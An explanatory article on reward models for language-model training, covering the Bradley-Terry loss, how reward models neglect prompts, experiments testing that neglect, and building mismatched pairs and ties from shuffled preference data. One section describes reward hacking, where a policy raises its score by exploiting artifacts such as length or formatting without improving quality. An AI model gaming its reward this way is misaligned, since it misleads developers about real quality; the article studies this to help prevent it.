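# Training reward models on responses borrowed from other prompts

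## What problem are mismatched pairs meant to solve?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and scores the quality of the response. Developers of chat assistants need one because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or courteous answer, but people and other language models can usually choose between two answers. The reward model learns from many such comparisons and then scores new responses in place of the judges. Mismatched pairs are added to the comparisons to keep the model from learning to score responses almost independently of the prompt.

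Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, they adjust the language model, called the policy in this step, so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model.

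Preference data consists of preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". These labels are relative. Lambert points out that the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative the annotator saw next to it, and both may be wrong.

### From comparisons to a reward

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It treats a comparison like a game between two players, each with a fixed ability, whose outcome is partly chance; from enough results one can estimate the abilities. In RLHF the players are responses and the ability is the reward $r(x, y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

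$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

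$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

with $y_w$ for the chosen (winning) response and $y_l$ for the rejected (losing) one.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so anything in the score that depends on the prompt alone, such as a general bonus for easy questions, cancels out. The difference still includes anything that depends on the response alone. The network is usually a language model with one small extra layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into a number. That text includes the prompt, so the network can use it, but the loss does not require it to.

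The other common form is the pairwise ranking model, which reads the prompt and both responses together and outputs "A" or "B". The probability of "A" is used as the probability that the first response is better. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) chose this form in *RRM*, which introduced the robust reward model, because it performed better. They randomly swapped the order of the responses during training so that the model could not infer the label from position. A pairwise model is more flexible than a Bradley-Terry model because it does not have to give each response its own score. But it can also compare the responses with each other while ignoring the prompt.

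### Why ordinary pairs cannot expose the fault

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, split the reward into a sum of two parts:

$$r(x, y) = r_1(x, y) + r_2(y).$$

The response-only reward $r_2$, called the prompt-free reward, stays the same whatever prompt the response is paired with, while $r_1$ changes with the prompt. A sound reward model should rely mostly on $r_1$, since whether a response is a good answer depends on the prompt.

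Ordinary training data does almost nothing to make a reward model's scores depend on the prompt. There are so many more possible responses than any dataset can hold that, as Mao and colleagues observe, different training examples typically contain different response pairs. Each response therefore usually appears with only one prompt. Suppose a reward model fits the data well and its scores do depend on the prompt. We can define a new score $f(y)$ as the score the model gave $y$ with the one prompt it appeared with. This $f$ doesn't depend on the prompt, yet its loss on the training set is exactly the same. The argument doesn't apply to the few stock replies that may appear with many prompts, such as a bare "Yes" or a standard refusal, but these are exceptions.

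A neural network is not a lookup table, so whether training produces something close to $f$ has to be measured. But by this argument, a low training loss is no evidence that the model uses the prompt. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source is also weak evidence, because both responses in each pair were written for the prompt. Both are therefore on topic, and the comparison depends on other differences.

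Some of those other things are artifacts, which are features of a response that predict the label without making the response a better answer to its prompt. The best-known artifact is length. Liu and colleagues also identify bold type, bullet points and stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response:". *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several artifacts by counting features such as characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold type. It also measures the share of words that a response has in common with the prompt. A reward based on this overlap doesn't depend on the response alone, because the overlap changes when the prompt does.

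A longer answer may well be more complete, and a recipe is easier to follow in numbered steps, so length and formatting are not always artifacts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolates the length artifact by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases while keeping its other features the same. If the score rises, the model is rewarding length itself.

Liu and colleagues give a simple example of the problem. If 80% of the chosen responses in a dataset are longer than the rejected ones, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. This shortcut also lowers the training loss. A pairwise model that always gave the longer response a probability of 0.8 would have an average loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a model that gave both responses in every pair equal probability.

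Mao and colleagues built a dataset with this skew from SHP, an open collection of preference pairs, and trained a small Llama model on it. The longer response was the chosen one in four-fifths of the pairs. They estimated that the response-only part of the reward gap grew quickly on those pairs and fell on the remaining fifth, where the preference for length worked against the correct label. The part that depended on the prompt also grew, but more slowly, so a model trained on skewed data still learns about prompts but learns the length shortcut sooner.

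Real data is less lopsided. In the mixture of 700,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues used, about 60% of the chosen responses were longer. A model that always gave the longer response a 60% chance of being chosen would lower the loss only from 0.69 to 0.67, so length alone explains little of such data.

Even a small skew in the training data can bias a reward model. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on a filtered dataset, and it preferred responses with lists 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which only the preferred response had a list, making up 0.7% of the data, that figure rose to 77.5%.

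Benchmarks can also contain artifacts. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found one in the math problems of RewardBench, a standard accuracy test for reward models. The correct solution always had its final answer in a typeset box, and the wrong one always had it under the heading "# Answer". When the researchers swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy could drop from above 95% to 73%.

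Liu and colleagues also state the problem in causal terms. They suppose that a label can have two causes, the quality of a response relative to its prompt and the artifacts in the two responses, and prove that ordinary data cannot always show that the artifacts have no influence. Their proof takes the extreme case in which artifact and quality are perfectly correlated, so one can move weight from quality to the artifact without changing any predicted probability. No real dataset will meet that condition exactly, which makes the proof weaker than it may look. The argument from distinct responses is more worrying because it needs no correlation.

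### Why it matters once a policy chases the score

Developers build reward models to optimise against them. If the models only judged pairs like those in their training sets, a token counter that was right four times in five might be tolerable. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting finished reward models, lists two uses for the score: choosing among candidate responses and providing the signal for training a policy. It aims to correct for attributes including length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so the problem was still a concern in 2026.

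In best-of-N, the usual way to choose among candidates, the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the one that the reward model scores highest is kept. With the token counter as the reward model, best-of-64 always returns the longest of the 64 responses, whatever the user asked. The counter's 80% accuracy on the original pairs does not show that those longest responses are any good. Because all 64 responses are attempts at the same prompt, they may also differ little in substance, and then a reward model's modest preference for bold type can determine which one is kept.

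Training goes further because it changes the policy itself. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, receives scores and shifts towards whatever scored well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips this loop and trains the policy directly on preference pairs, making each chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. A reward model can still supply the pairs. Liu and colleagues had the policy write five responses per prompt and used the reward model to pick the best and the worst. If the reward model favours long answers, the chosen responses will tend to be longer than the rejected ones, and the policy will learn to write longer answers.

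This is called reward hacking, where the score goes up but the quality does not. Lambert describes the reward as a proxy for what people want, which is why optimising hard against it tends to overshoot. Wu and colleagues add that reward models are easy to overfit because their training sets are usually small, and that a policy in training will exploit whatever spurious patterns they have picked up. A reward that depends only on the response is especially easy to exploit because the policy can earn it with the same habit under every prompt.

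### Swapping the answers

The remedy is to break the rule that each response appears with one prompt only. Take two prompts, one asking for a lentil soup recipe and the other asking whether a self-employed person can deduct the cost of a home office. Each comes with a full answer, which is the chosen one, and a terse answer, which is the rejected one. The recipe happens to be the longer of the two full answers. Now let the full answers compete under each other's prompts:

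| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected | Does the longer response win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | Full recipe | Terse recipe | Yes |
| Tax | Full tax answer | Terse tax answer | Yes |
| Soup | Full recipe | Full tax answer | Yes |
| Tax | Full tax answer | Full recipe | No |

The first two rows are ordinary pairs, and a token counter gets both right. The last two are mismatched pairs, in which the prompt's own response (one written for it) is preferred to a borrowed response (one taken from another prompt's data). The token counter gets the soup row right and the tax row wrong.

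No other response-only score can do better. It would have to put the recipe above the tax answer and the tax answer above the recipe. Write $d$ for the lead that such a score gives the recipe. The Bradley-Terry loss on the two mismatched pairs together is

$$\log(1 + e^{-d}) + \log(1 + e^{d}),$$

which is smallest at $d = 0$, where it equals $2\log 2$. That is 0.69 per pair, the loss of a coin toss. Any lead that the recipe earns from its length, its formatting or its cheerful tone helps on the soup prompt and costs more on the tax prompt. A model that reads the prompt has no such difficulty.

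Much of this argument's appeal is that it applies to more than length. A developer who wants to penalise length must first know that length is the problem. Liu and colleagues stress that many artifacts are hard to observe, so a list of corrections will always be incomplete. Swapped answers work against any feature that a response keeps when it is moved to another prompt, including features nobody has thought of. Liu and colleagues' method makes such pairs in bulk by shuffling an existing dataset, and adds pairs of borrowed responses labelled as ties.

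### Qualities that are good under any prompt

This generality is also a problem, because some properties of a response should count whatever the prompt is. Working instructions for making a nerve agent are a bad response to every prompt, so a reward model is correct to score them low even if it ignores the prompt. The response-only part of the reward can include this kind of harmlessness, which is a real quality, as well as artifacts, and the arithmetic above does not distinguish between them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes preferences should depend only on the prompt-related signal, and they name safety as a case where this assumption is wrong.

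Refusals complicate the matter. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure how closely a response fits its prompt by trying to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response. A harmful answer that does what the user asked can score well on this measure, while a safe refusal may look off-topic. They had to switch off their correction and use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for pairs in which the chosen response looked more off-topic than the rejected one by too wide a margin.

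## Do reward models really ignore the prompt?

Ordinary training doesn't penalize a reward model for ignoring the prompt, but we can't infer from this how much existing models ignore it. To find out, researchers have kept the responses fixed and deleted the prompt, replaced it with an unrelated one, or changed a detail in it. These tests measure different things, which is the main reason their results seem to conflict.

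### What each test can show

Suppose a language model is given a word problem in which Mia buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7 pencils. Asked how many she has left, the model writes "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 7 = 29."

Suppose we delete the problem from a reward model's input and keep the solution. A teacher could still check the arithmetic and guess most of the problem from the solution. If the model gives the same score as before, it may be ignoring the problem, or the solution may already contain everything the problem would add. This test can't distinguish between the two explanations. The input is also unlike those in training, so if the score does change, the odd format may be the only reason.

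If we put the same solution under a question about the area of a triangle, the arithmetic is still right but the answer, 29, is wrong, so a score that stays high is clearly a mistake. Replacing the prompt is therefore a fairer test than deleting it, but it is an easy test because the solution and the question have nothing in common.

A changed detail is harder to detect. If the boxes hold 15 pencils, the answer is 38, and the old solution is wrong, although it is on topic and shares most of its content with the problem. A reward model can detect the error only if its score depends on the numbers in the problem.

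It also matters whether a researcher looks at the scores or at the ranking of the responses. Consider a reward of the form

$$r(x, y) = a(x) + f(y),$$

where $a$ depends only on the prompt and $f$ only on the response. Each new prompt shifts all the scores, so a test that looked at single scores would find that the model is sensitive to the prompt. But the order of the responses never changes, and best-of-N would pick the same response whatever the user had asked. This is a real possibility for models trained on preference pairs, because the Bradley-Terry loss leaves $a$ free. Mao and colleagues warn for this reason that rewards under different prompts can have entirely different scales. The opposite can happen too: a tiny change in the scores can reverse the order of two responses that were nearly tied.

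### Maths solutions without their questions

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, ran all of these tests on reward models for mathematics. Such models estimate the probability that a solution is correct and learn from solutions labeled right or wrong, not from preference pairs. An outcome reward model scores the solution as a whole, while a process reward model scores each step. For the process models, Xu and colleagues used the score of the last step. They tested two process models from the Skywork-o1 family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and two Llama models with 8 billion parameters each, one outcome model and one process model. The problems came from five benchmarks, ranging from the grade-school word problems of GSM8K to OlympiadBench.

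A small Qwen model wrote 32 solutions to each question, and the smaller Skywork model scored each solution twice, once with the original input and once with an altered one. The paper plots the absolute difference between the two scores. Deleting the question changed the scores least, less than deleting half of the solution's steps. Swapping questions between problems changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K.

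Xu and colleagues conclude that the models check whether a solution is internally consistent and hardly need to understand the problem, but the experiment with numbers fits that conclusion badly. Someone who carefully checked solutions against the question would also change their verdict most often when the numbers changed, because a correct solution would become wrong. The absolute difference doesn't show whether the scores fell, as they should have, or rose, but it does show that details of the question affect them.

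Substituting an unrelated question changed the scores less than changing a few numbers did. This is odd, because either change should take a correct solution from a high score to a low one. Perhaps the training data contains many solutions with a miscopied or miscalculated number but hardly any that answer a different question, so training does little to determine the score in that case. This is a guess based on the results of one small reward model, but if it is right, it is a reason to train reward models on such cases.

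The rankings are more informative. Xu and colleagues had a larger Qwen model write between 4 and 32 solutions per question and compared how the smaller Skywork model ranked them before and after each alteration. Deleting the question changed the order least, whatever the number of solutions. They also ran best-of-N with all four reward models. The table shows the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four of the benchmarks, in percent, for the largest N reported in each case. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the solutions for the Skywork reward models, and a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote them for the Llama reward models.

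| Reward model | N | Without selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process, 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork process, 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama outcome, 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama process, 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues stress the first row, where removing the question lowered accuracy only from 66.5 to 66.1. But the reward model in that row, the smaller Skywork model, had added only 2.1 points, so it had little to lose. The share of the gain that disappeared is a better measure. It was about a fifth for this model and 7% for the larger Skywork model. The Llama models had larger gains, and the process model lost 23% of its gain while the outcome model lost 29%, or three points of accuracy. The models kept most of their gain without the question, but including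 it did help.

Reward models can also judge many solutions without the question because a worked solution usually restates its problem. "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 7 = 29" contains every number in the pencil problem, and if the second step had given 31, the mistake would be clear from the solution alone. The question is essential when a solution is sound but solves a different problem, for example by adding the 7 pencils instead of subtracting them. If most wrong solutions contain a visible error, even a perfect judge would lose little accuracy without the question. The small effect of deleting the question may therefore be due more to the kinds of mistakes solutions contain than to reward models ignoring the question.

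The models do not ignore the question altogether, as the last column of the table shows. A reward that depended only on the response would rank the solutions the same way under any question, so it would be equally accurate with the right question and the wrong one. With the wrong question, the gain of the larger Skywork model almost vanished, and both Llama models fell below the accuracy of their policy without selection. On GSM8K, the outcome model's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 53.8%, slightly below the 54.0% from taking solutions without selection. A perfect judge would behave in roughly the same way, because all the candidates are wrong answers to the substituted question, and there is no reason to prefer one that solves the original problem.

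Only the smaller Skywork model kept a substantial share of its gain, about half. We would expect this if the model partly ignored the prompt, but half of the gain is only one point of accuracy, too little to support a strong conclusion.

Xu and colleagues see the damage from wrong questions as more evidence that the models reward consistency over understanding. They may be right, but consistency with the question is a large part of what a reward model for mathematics should check. Their results fit a model that compares the solution with the question when there is one and otherwise judges the steps alone.

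### Preference models under swapped prompts

Mathematics is a favorable case because an answer's correctness doesn't depend on how well it reads. Chat responses have no such clear standard of correctness, and the reward models that score them usually learn from preference pairs. Mao and colleagues tested one of these models, the openly available QRM-Llama3-8B, on two of the datasets it was trained on. For each pair, they calculated the reward gap, which is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. They then recalculated the gap for the same two responses after replacing the prompt with others drawn at random from the dataset.

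The gaps still centered on their original values. If the model scored one of two tax answers much higher than the other under the tax question, it typically scored that answer higher by a similar margin under a question about soup. By this measurement, the response-only part accounts for most of the typical gap in QRM-Llama3-8B.

This is the most direct evidence of neglect in a chat reward model, and because it uses gaps, it avoids the problem with single scores. Still, it is easy to read too much into it. Suppose a reward model adds 5 points to any response that is on topic and otherwise scores only how well the response is written. The full tax answer earns 3 points for its writing and the terse one earns 1:

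| Prompt | Full tax answer | Terse tax answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 3 + 5 = 8 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 2 |
| Soup | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Both tax answers lose the same amount when they move to the soup prompt, so the gap between them doesn't change, and in this test the model seems to ignore the prompt completely. Yet under the soup prompt it would never score a tax answer above an ordinary soup recipe, because the recipe would get the 5 points and the tax answer would not. Mao and colleagues measured how far the prompt affects the choice between two responses written for the same prompt. A reward model makes that choice in best-of-N, so the result matters in practice. But it doesn't show that QRM-Llama3-8B would fail to detect a borrowed response.

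There are other reasons for caution. The model was trained on these pairs with the same labels, so its preferences may be more rigid on them than on new responses. Averaging over many random prompts can also hide individual prompts that reverse the preference. And when both responses are off topic, preferring the better written one is arguably acceptable, though a model that used the prompt properly should tend to score them closer together, since neither helps the user.

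Mao and colleagues also trained a model on data that no response-only reward can fit. They took pairs from SHP and added a copy of each with the label reversed and an extra sentence at the end of the prompt. In that sentence, they asked for a response as short as possible if the originally chosen response was the longer one, and as long as possible otherwise. Each pair of responses therefore occurs with both labels, and a model needs the prompt to tell which one applies.

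A Llama model with 1 billion parameters averaged 46.4% on RewardBench after training on the mixture, compared with 52.0% after training on the original pairs alone. Mao and colleagues estimated that the response-only part of its reward had come to dominate, and that this part favored the responses the original labels had rejected. The model had apparently also applied the reversed labels to prompts without the extra sentence. Both scores are close to chance, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger models. It does show that contradictory labels can make a response-only reward fit the data poorly without ensuring that training finds a reward that fits well.

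### Hiding the prompt during training

All the tests so far alter the input to a trained reward model. Another test is to train a model on the responses alone and see how often it predicts the label. This measures the data more than the reward model. If the responses are enough to predict most labels, a reward model trained on the same data could do so without using the prompt. In the RRM training mixture, length alone predicts the label about 60% of the time, and a trained network could use many more clues.

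The idea comes from research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In 2018, several researchers gave classifiers only the second sentence, and the classifiers still predicted the labels well above chance, partly because the people who wrote contradictions tended to use words like "nobody" and "never". Such a result shows that a dataset permits a shortcut, but a model that sees the whole input may not take it.

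### Four good answers and four different users

Swapping the prompt usually leaves both responses off topic, and then it is debatable which one should be preferred. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) avoids this problem with a benchmark that keeps a set of four responses fixed and varies the prompt so that each response is best exactly once.

Zhou and Li begin with an ordinary prompt and have language models write four responses in clearly different styles, varying in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another language model then reads all four and writes a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that response is the most suitable without naming its style. In a set about the meaning of armed robbery, a terse, highly formal definition suits someone drafting legal documents, while a long, casual explanation suits someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers.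 Each new prompt also gets two paraphrases, which makes 12 prompts per set. The benchmark has 1,097 sets, drawn from chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For mathematics and code, Zhou and Li checked that the answers were correct, so that a reward model couldn't rule out a response just because its answer was wrong.

The design gives an exact baseline for a model that ignores the prompt. Such a model always scores the same one of the four responses highest, and that response is right for only one of the four users, so its accuracy at picking the best of four is 25%. When it compares two of the responses, it picks the same one under both of their prompts and is right under only one, so its accuracy is 50%. The arithmetic is the same as for the swapped soup and tax answers, but here all the responses are on topic.

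Zhou and Li tested 24 models, or ways of using a model as a judge. The best accuracy was 49.3% when choosing among four responses and 70.0% when choosing between two. The median model reached about 37% and 61%. Suppose, as a rough simplification, that a model either identifies what the user wants or picks the response it would favor regardless of the prompt. Then the best model identified what the user wanted in about a third of cases, and the median model in about a sixth.

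Some low scores here may come from ties rather than from neglect of the prompt. Zhou and Li count a comparison as correct only if the right response has the strictly higher score. Some judges gave each response a whole number from 1 to 10, so they probably lost many comparisons to ties. Llama-3.1-8B, used this way, picked the best of four responses only 9.6% of the time, far less often than a model that ignored the prompt but never gave two responses the same score would.

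Accuracy alone can't show whether a reward model ignores the prompt. Zhou and Li also counted how often each model ranked all four responses in the same order under all three wordings of a prompt. A reward that depended only on the response would do so every time. The highest figure among the 24 models was about 60%, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the most accurate model on pairs, reached 58%, so none of them ignored the prompt. RM-Mistral-7B, a reward model trained on preference data, looks as if it did, with an accuracy of 50.0% on pairs and 25.2% on picking from four, but its ranking also changed with the wording. In such cases the prompt influences the ranking without making it more accurate, which is hardly better for a user than ignoring the prompt. A test that only measured whether the ranking changed would have missed this problem.

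Two features of the benchmark probably make the models look worse than they are. First, language models wrote the prompts and responses. Other language models filtered them, and Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the sets by hand, but some answer keys are surely still debatable, so a perfect score may not be attainable. Second, the benchmark concerns style, and the right style is hard to infer from a prompt. A reward model that can't tell which explanation of armed robbery would suit a teenager may still easily reject an off-topic response, such as a soup recipe.

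### How much neglect, and in which models

In Zhou and Li's tests, models trained to output a score generally did well, while models trained with DPO did worse. A DPO model has no separate reward, but comparing how probable a response is under the model before and after training gives an implicit one. The Tulu 3 family offers a fairly clean comparison because it includes an 8-billion-parameter model of each type. The explicit reward model picked the best of four responses 39.3% of the time and the DPO model 31.1%, not far above the 25% that a reward based only on the response would get.

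Reading the prompt and the competing responses together evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will use the prompt. Mao and colleagues suggest that this format may reduce neglect of the prompt because it draws on the language model's ability to understand the whole text, but they did not measure the effect. Zhou and Li's results give the idea only limited support. When they asked language models to rank all four responses at once, Qwen3-235B had the highest accuracy, 49.3%, but it repeated its ranking across paraphrases only 16% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B scored 24.9%, which is chance. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which is much smaller than Qwen3-235B and scores each response separately, reached 49.2%.

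Performance also varies by task. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B picked the right response 56% of the time in chat but only 42% in reasoning, where Zhou and Li think derivations and code leave less room for differences in style. Most of the mathematical reward models that Xu and colleagues tested were very sensitive to a wrong question, so a model could be poor at matching style to a user but good at detecting a wrong question.

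The evidence therefore supports partial neglect. The prompt has some influence on the rankings of every model in these two sets of experiments. But when all the responses are on topic, which is when developers use reward models most, the prompt often has much less influence than it should. Neither the stable gaps in QRM-Llama3-8B nor the low scores on RMGAP show how well ordinary chat reward models reject a response to some other prompt.

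## How are the pairs built, and when is the label wrong?

A developer who already has a preference dataset can make mismatched pairs in bulk by moving existing responses to other prompts. Nobody has to write or judge a response, because a rule labels each pair based on where the responses came from rather than their content. The rule is easy to apply and usually right, but it sometimes gives a label that no sensible judge would give.

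### Fifteen comparisons from three examples

Liu and colleagues make two shuffled copies of an ordinary preference dataset and line them up with the original, so each example gets two random partners. Each group of three examples contains three prompts and six responses. The six responses form 15 pairs, and each pair could go under any of the three prompts, which makes 45 possible comparisons. For simplicity, Liu and colleagues keep only the 15 that use the first example's prompt. This excludes no type of comparison, because every example comes first in one group.

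Suppose the soup and tax prompts from earlier end up in a group with a request for help with a burglary:

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| How do I make lentil soup? | Full recipe | Terse recipe |
| Can I deduct my home office? | Full tax answer | Terse tax answer |
| How do I pick my neighbor's lock? | Refusal | Lock-picking instructions |

A response is a prompt's own if it comes from the same example as the prompt. Three rules then settle every label:

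- If both responses are the prompt's own, the original label stands.
- If only one of them is the prompt's own, that one wins.
- If both are borrowed, they tie.

A comparison of the last kind is a mismatched tie. With the soup prompt first, the rules give the following 15 comparisons:

| Response A | Response B | Label | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | Terse recipe | A wins | Original pair |
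| Full recipe | Full tax answer | A wins | Mismatched pair |
| Full recipe | Terse tax answer | A wins | Mismatched pair |
| Full recipe | Refusal | A wins | Mismatched pair |
| Full recipe | Lock-picking instructions | A wins | Mismatched pair |
| Terse recipe | Full tax answer | A wins | Mismatched pair |
| Terse recipe | Terse tax answer | A wins | Mismatched pair |
| Terse recipe | Refusal | A wins | Mismatched pair |
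| Terse recipe | Lock-picking instructions | A wins | Mismatched pair |
| Full tax answer | Terse tax answer | Tie | Mismatched tie |
| Full tax answer | Refusal | Tie | Mismatched tie |
| Full tax answer | Lock-picking instructions | Tie | Mismatched tie |
| Terse tax answer | Refusal | Tie | Mismatched tie |
| Terse tax answer | Lock-picking instructions | Tie | Mismatched tie |
| Refusal | Lock-picking instructions | Tie | Mismatched tie |

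So each original pair yields 14 new comparisons, 8 of them mismatched pairs and 6 mismatched ties. Liu and colleagues' sample code goes through the three lists together and writes one record per comparison, with the prompt, the two responses and a flag for ties.

Shuffling, unlike drawing partners at random for each example, ensures that every response wins as many mismatched pairs as it loses. A shuffled copy contains every example exactly once, so every example comes first in one group and serves as a partner in two others. Each of the example's responses wins four mismatched pairs in the group where the example comes first, and loses two in each of the other groups. Before any filtering, the winners and the losers are therefore the same texts, with the same average length and the same number of bullet points. The theory of what a reward model learns from the pairs is based on this balance,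 and some obvious repairs for bad labels destroy it.

The method builds only a small fraction of the possible pairs. With 700,000 examples, each prompt could appear in about 2.8 million mismatched pairs, and the method builds eight of them. Liu and colleagues' slides for the 2025 ICLR conference say it considers all possible combinations of a prompt and two responses across examples, but that is true only within each group of three examples. A developer could shuffle more often to build more pairs.

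### What the filter keeps

Fourteen new comparisons for each of 700,000 pairs would make 9.8 million. Liu and colleagues expected most of these to be too easy to teach the model anything, so they used an ordinary reward model to choose among them. They trained a pairwise model on the original pairs, starting from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open Google language model with 9 billion parameters. They then had it score a random half of the new comparisons and kept those for which

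$$|\hat{p} - p^*| \ge 0.2.$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the probability that the ordinary model gives to response A, and $p^*$ is the label's target value (1 if A wins, 0 if B wins, and 0.5 for a tie). The filter therefore keeps a mismatched pair if the model gives the prompt's own response a probability of 80% or less, and it keeps a tie if the model gives either response 70% or more. On a Bradley-Terry scale, the filter would discard a mismatched pair if the prompt's own response led by more than about 1.4 points, and a tie if the two scores were within about 0.85 points of each other.

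The final training set had 2.4 million comparisons, including the original pairs. From this we can work out how many of the new ones survived:

| Stage | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Original pairs | 0.7 million |
| New comparisons, 14 per pair | 9.8 million |
| Random half that the ordinary model scored | 4.9 million |
| New comparisons that survived | 1.7 million |
| Final training set | 2.4 million |

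The ordinary model's probability was at least 0.2 away from the label in about 35% of the scored comparisons, and only these were kept. That is a high rate for data that was supposed to be mostly easy.

Liu and colleagues don't break these comparisons down by type. The scored half must have contained about 2.8 million mismatched pairs and 2.1 million ties. The 1.7 million remaining comparisons could be any mix of the two, from 61% of the mismatched pairs and no ties to 81% of the ties and no mismatched pairs.

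Ties may have survived the filter more often than mismatched pairs. Ordinary training never teaches a model to be indifferent between two off-topic responses, and Mao and colleagues found that one chat reward model typically still preferred the same response when they replaced the prompt with a random one. A model like that would fail many ties, but it might still recognize most borrowed responses as worse than a prompt's own, and the filter would then discard most of the mismatched pairs. If so, the data that gave the method its name consisted largely of ties. This is an inference from a different model, though, and counting the surviving pairs by type would settle it.

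The filter also changes the balance between chosen and rejected responses. In the original pairs, the chosen responses are longer on average. In the full set of mismatched pairs, chosen and rejected responses have the same average length, so adding all of these pairs would shrink the difference but not reverse it. Liu and colleagues report, however, that the chosen responses in the final training data are slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones. The filter is the likely cause, because it kept the mismatched pairs in which the ordinary model scored the borrowed response about as high as the other one, or higher. If that model tended to score longer responses higher, the borrowed response in these pairs was often the longer one. The filtered pairs therefore counteract any bias in the ordinary model, while the unfiltered pairs would have been neutral.

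### How to train on a tie

Preference labels usually name a winner, and a tie has none. In a pairwise model, which outputs the probability $p$ that response A is better, the solution is to set the target to 0.5. The usual cross-entropy loss then becomes

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p).$$

The loss on a tie is smallest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.69, and it rises to 1.20 if the model gives either response a 90% chance of winning. Showing the model the same comparison many times, half the time with A as the winner and half the time with B, would have the same effect on average.

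A Bradley-Terry model scores each response separately, and Lu and colleagues describe ties as undefined under it. When they retrained RRM as a baseline for their own Bradley-Terry model, they had to add a separate loss for ties and chose the squared score difference, $\Delta^2$, where $\Delta = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$.

Another option is to keep the cross-entropy loss and use the Bradley-Terry probability for $p$. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this in a method called CROME, which also trains on ties. The loss for a tie is then

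$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

Both losses are smallest when the two scores are equal, but the squared loss penalizes large differences much more. For small differences, the cross-entropy loss exceeds its minimum by about $\Delta^2/8$, so the squared loss, $\Delta^2$, is already eight times as steep. As the difference grows, the slope of the cross-entropy loss never exceeds one half, while the slope of the squared loss keeps growing as $2\Delta$. When the scores are 4 points apart, the slope is 0.48 for the cross-entropy loss and 8 for the squared loss.

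A developer can offset part of this by giving ties less weight. Srivastava and colleagues include such a weight and set it to 1 in their experiments. But no single weight makes the two losses equivalent, because the squared loss always penalizes the largest differences relatively more. If a model has correctly learned to score a refusal far above dangerous instructions, wrongly labeling the two as a tie does much more damage under the squared loss. A comparison that favors one Bradley-Terry version of RRM may therefore not hold for another version with a different tie loss.

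With either loss, a tie constrains only the difference between two scores, so two off-topic responses could both score very high and still satisfy it. The mismatched pairs place them below the prompt's own responses.

### Keeping the pair and changing the prompt

In CROME, Srivastava and colleagues make each tie by putting both responses of a preference pair under an unrelated prompt. They call the result an irrelevant-query neutral. The pair is either an original one or a response and its rewrite. To produce the rewrites, a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first lists the qualities that make a good response to a given prompt, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. It then rewrites responses to make them better or worse in one of these qualities. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned to reward bullet points for their own sake. These ties should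 teach it that bullet points are valuable only if the content is relevant.

RRM already includes ties between the two responses of one pair under an unrelated prompt. Under the soup prompt, it ties the full tax answer with the terse one, and the refusal with the lock-picking instructions. These are two of the six ties in each group. The other four combine responses from different examples, such as the full tax answer and the refusal.

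An advantage of using the same pair is that only the prompt can explain why the label changes. The full and terse tax answers appear in the training data under the tax prompt, where the full answer wins, and again under the soup prompt, where they tie. A tie between the full tax answer and the refusal has no matching comparison, because no annotator compared those two responses under a prompt that both were written for.

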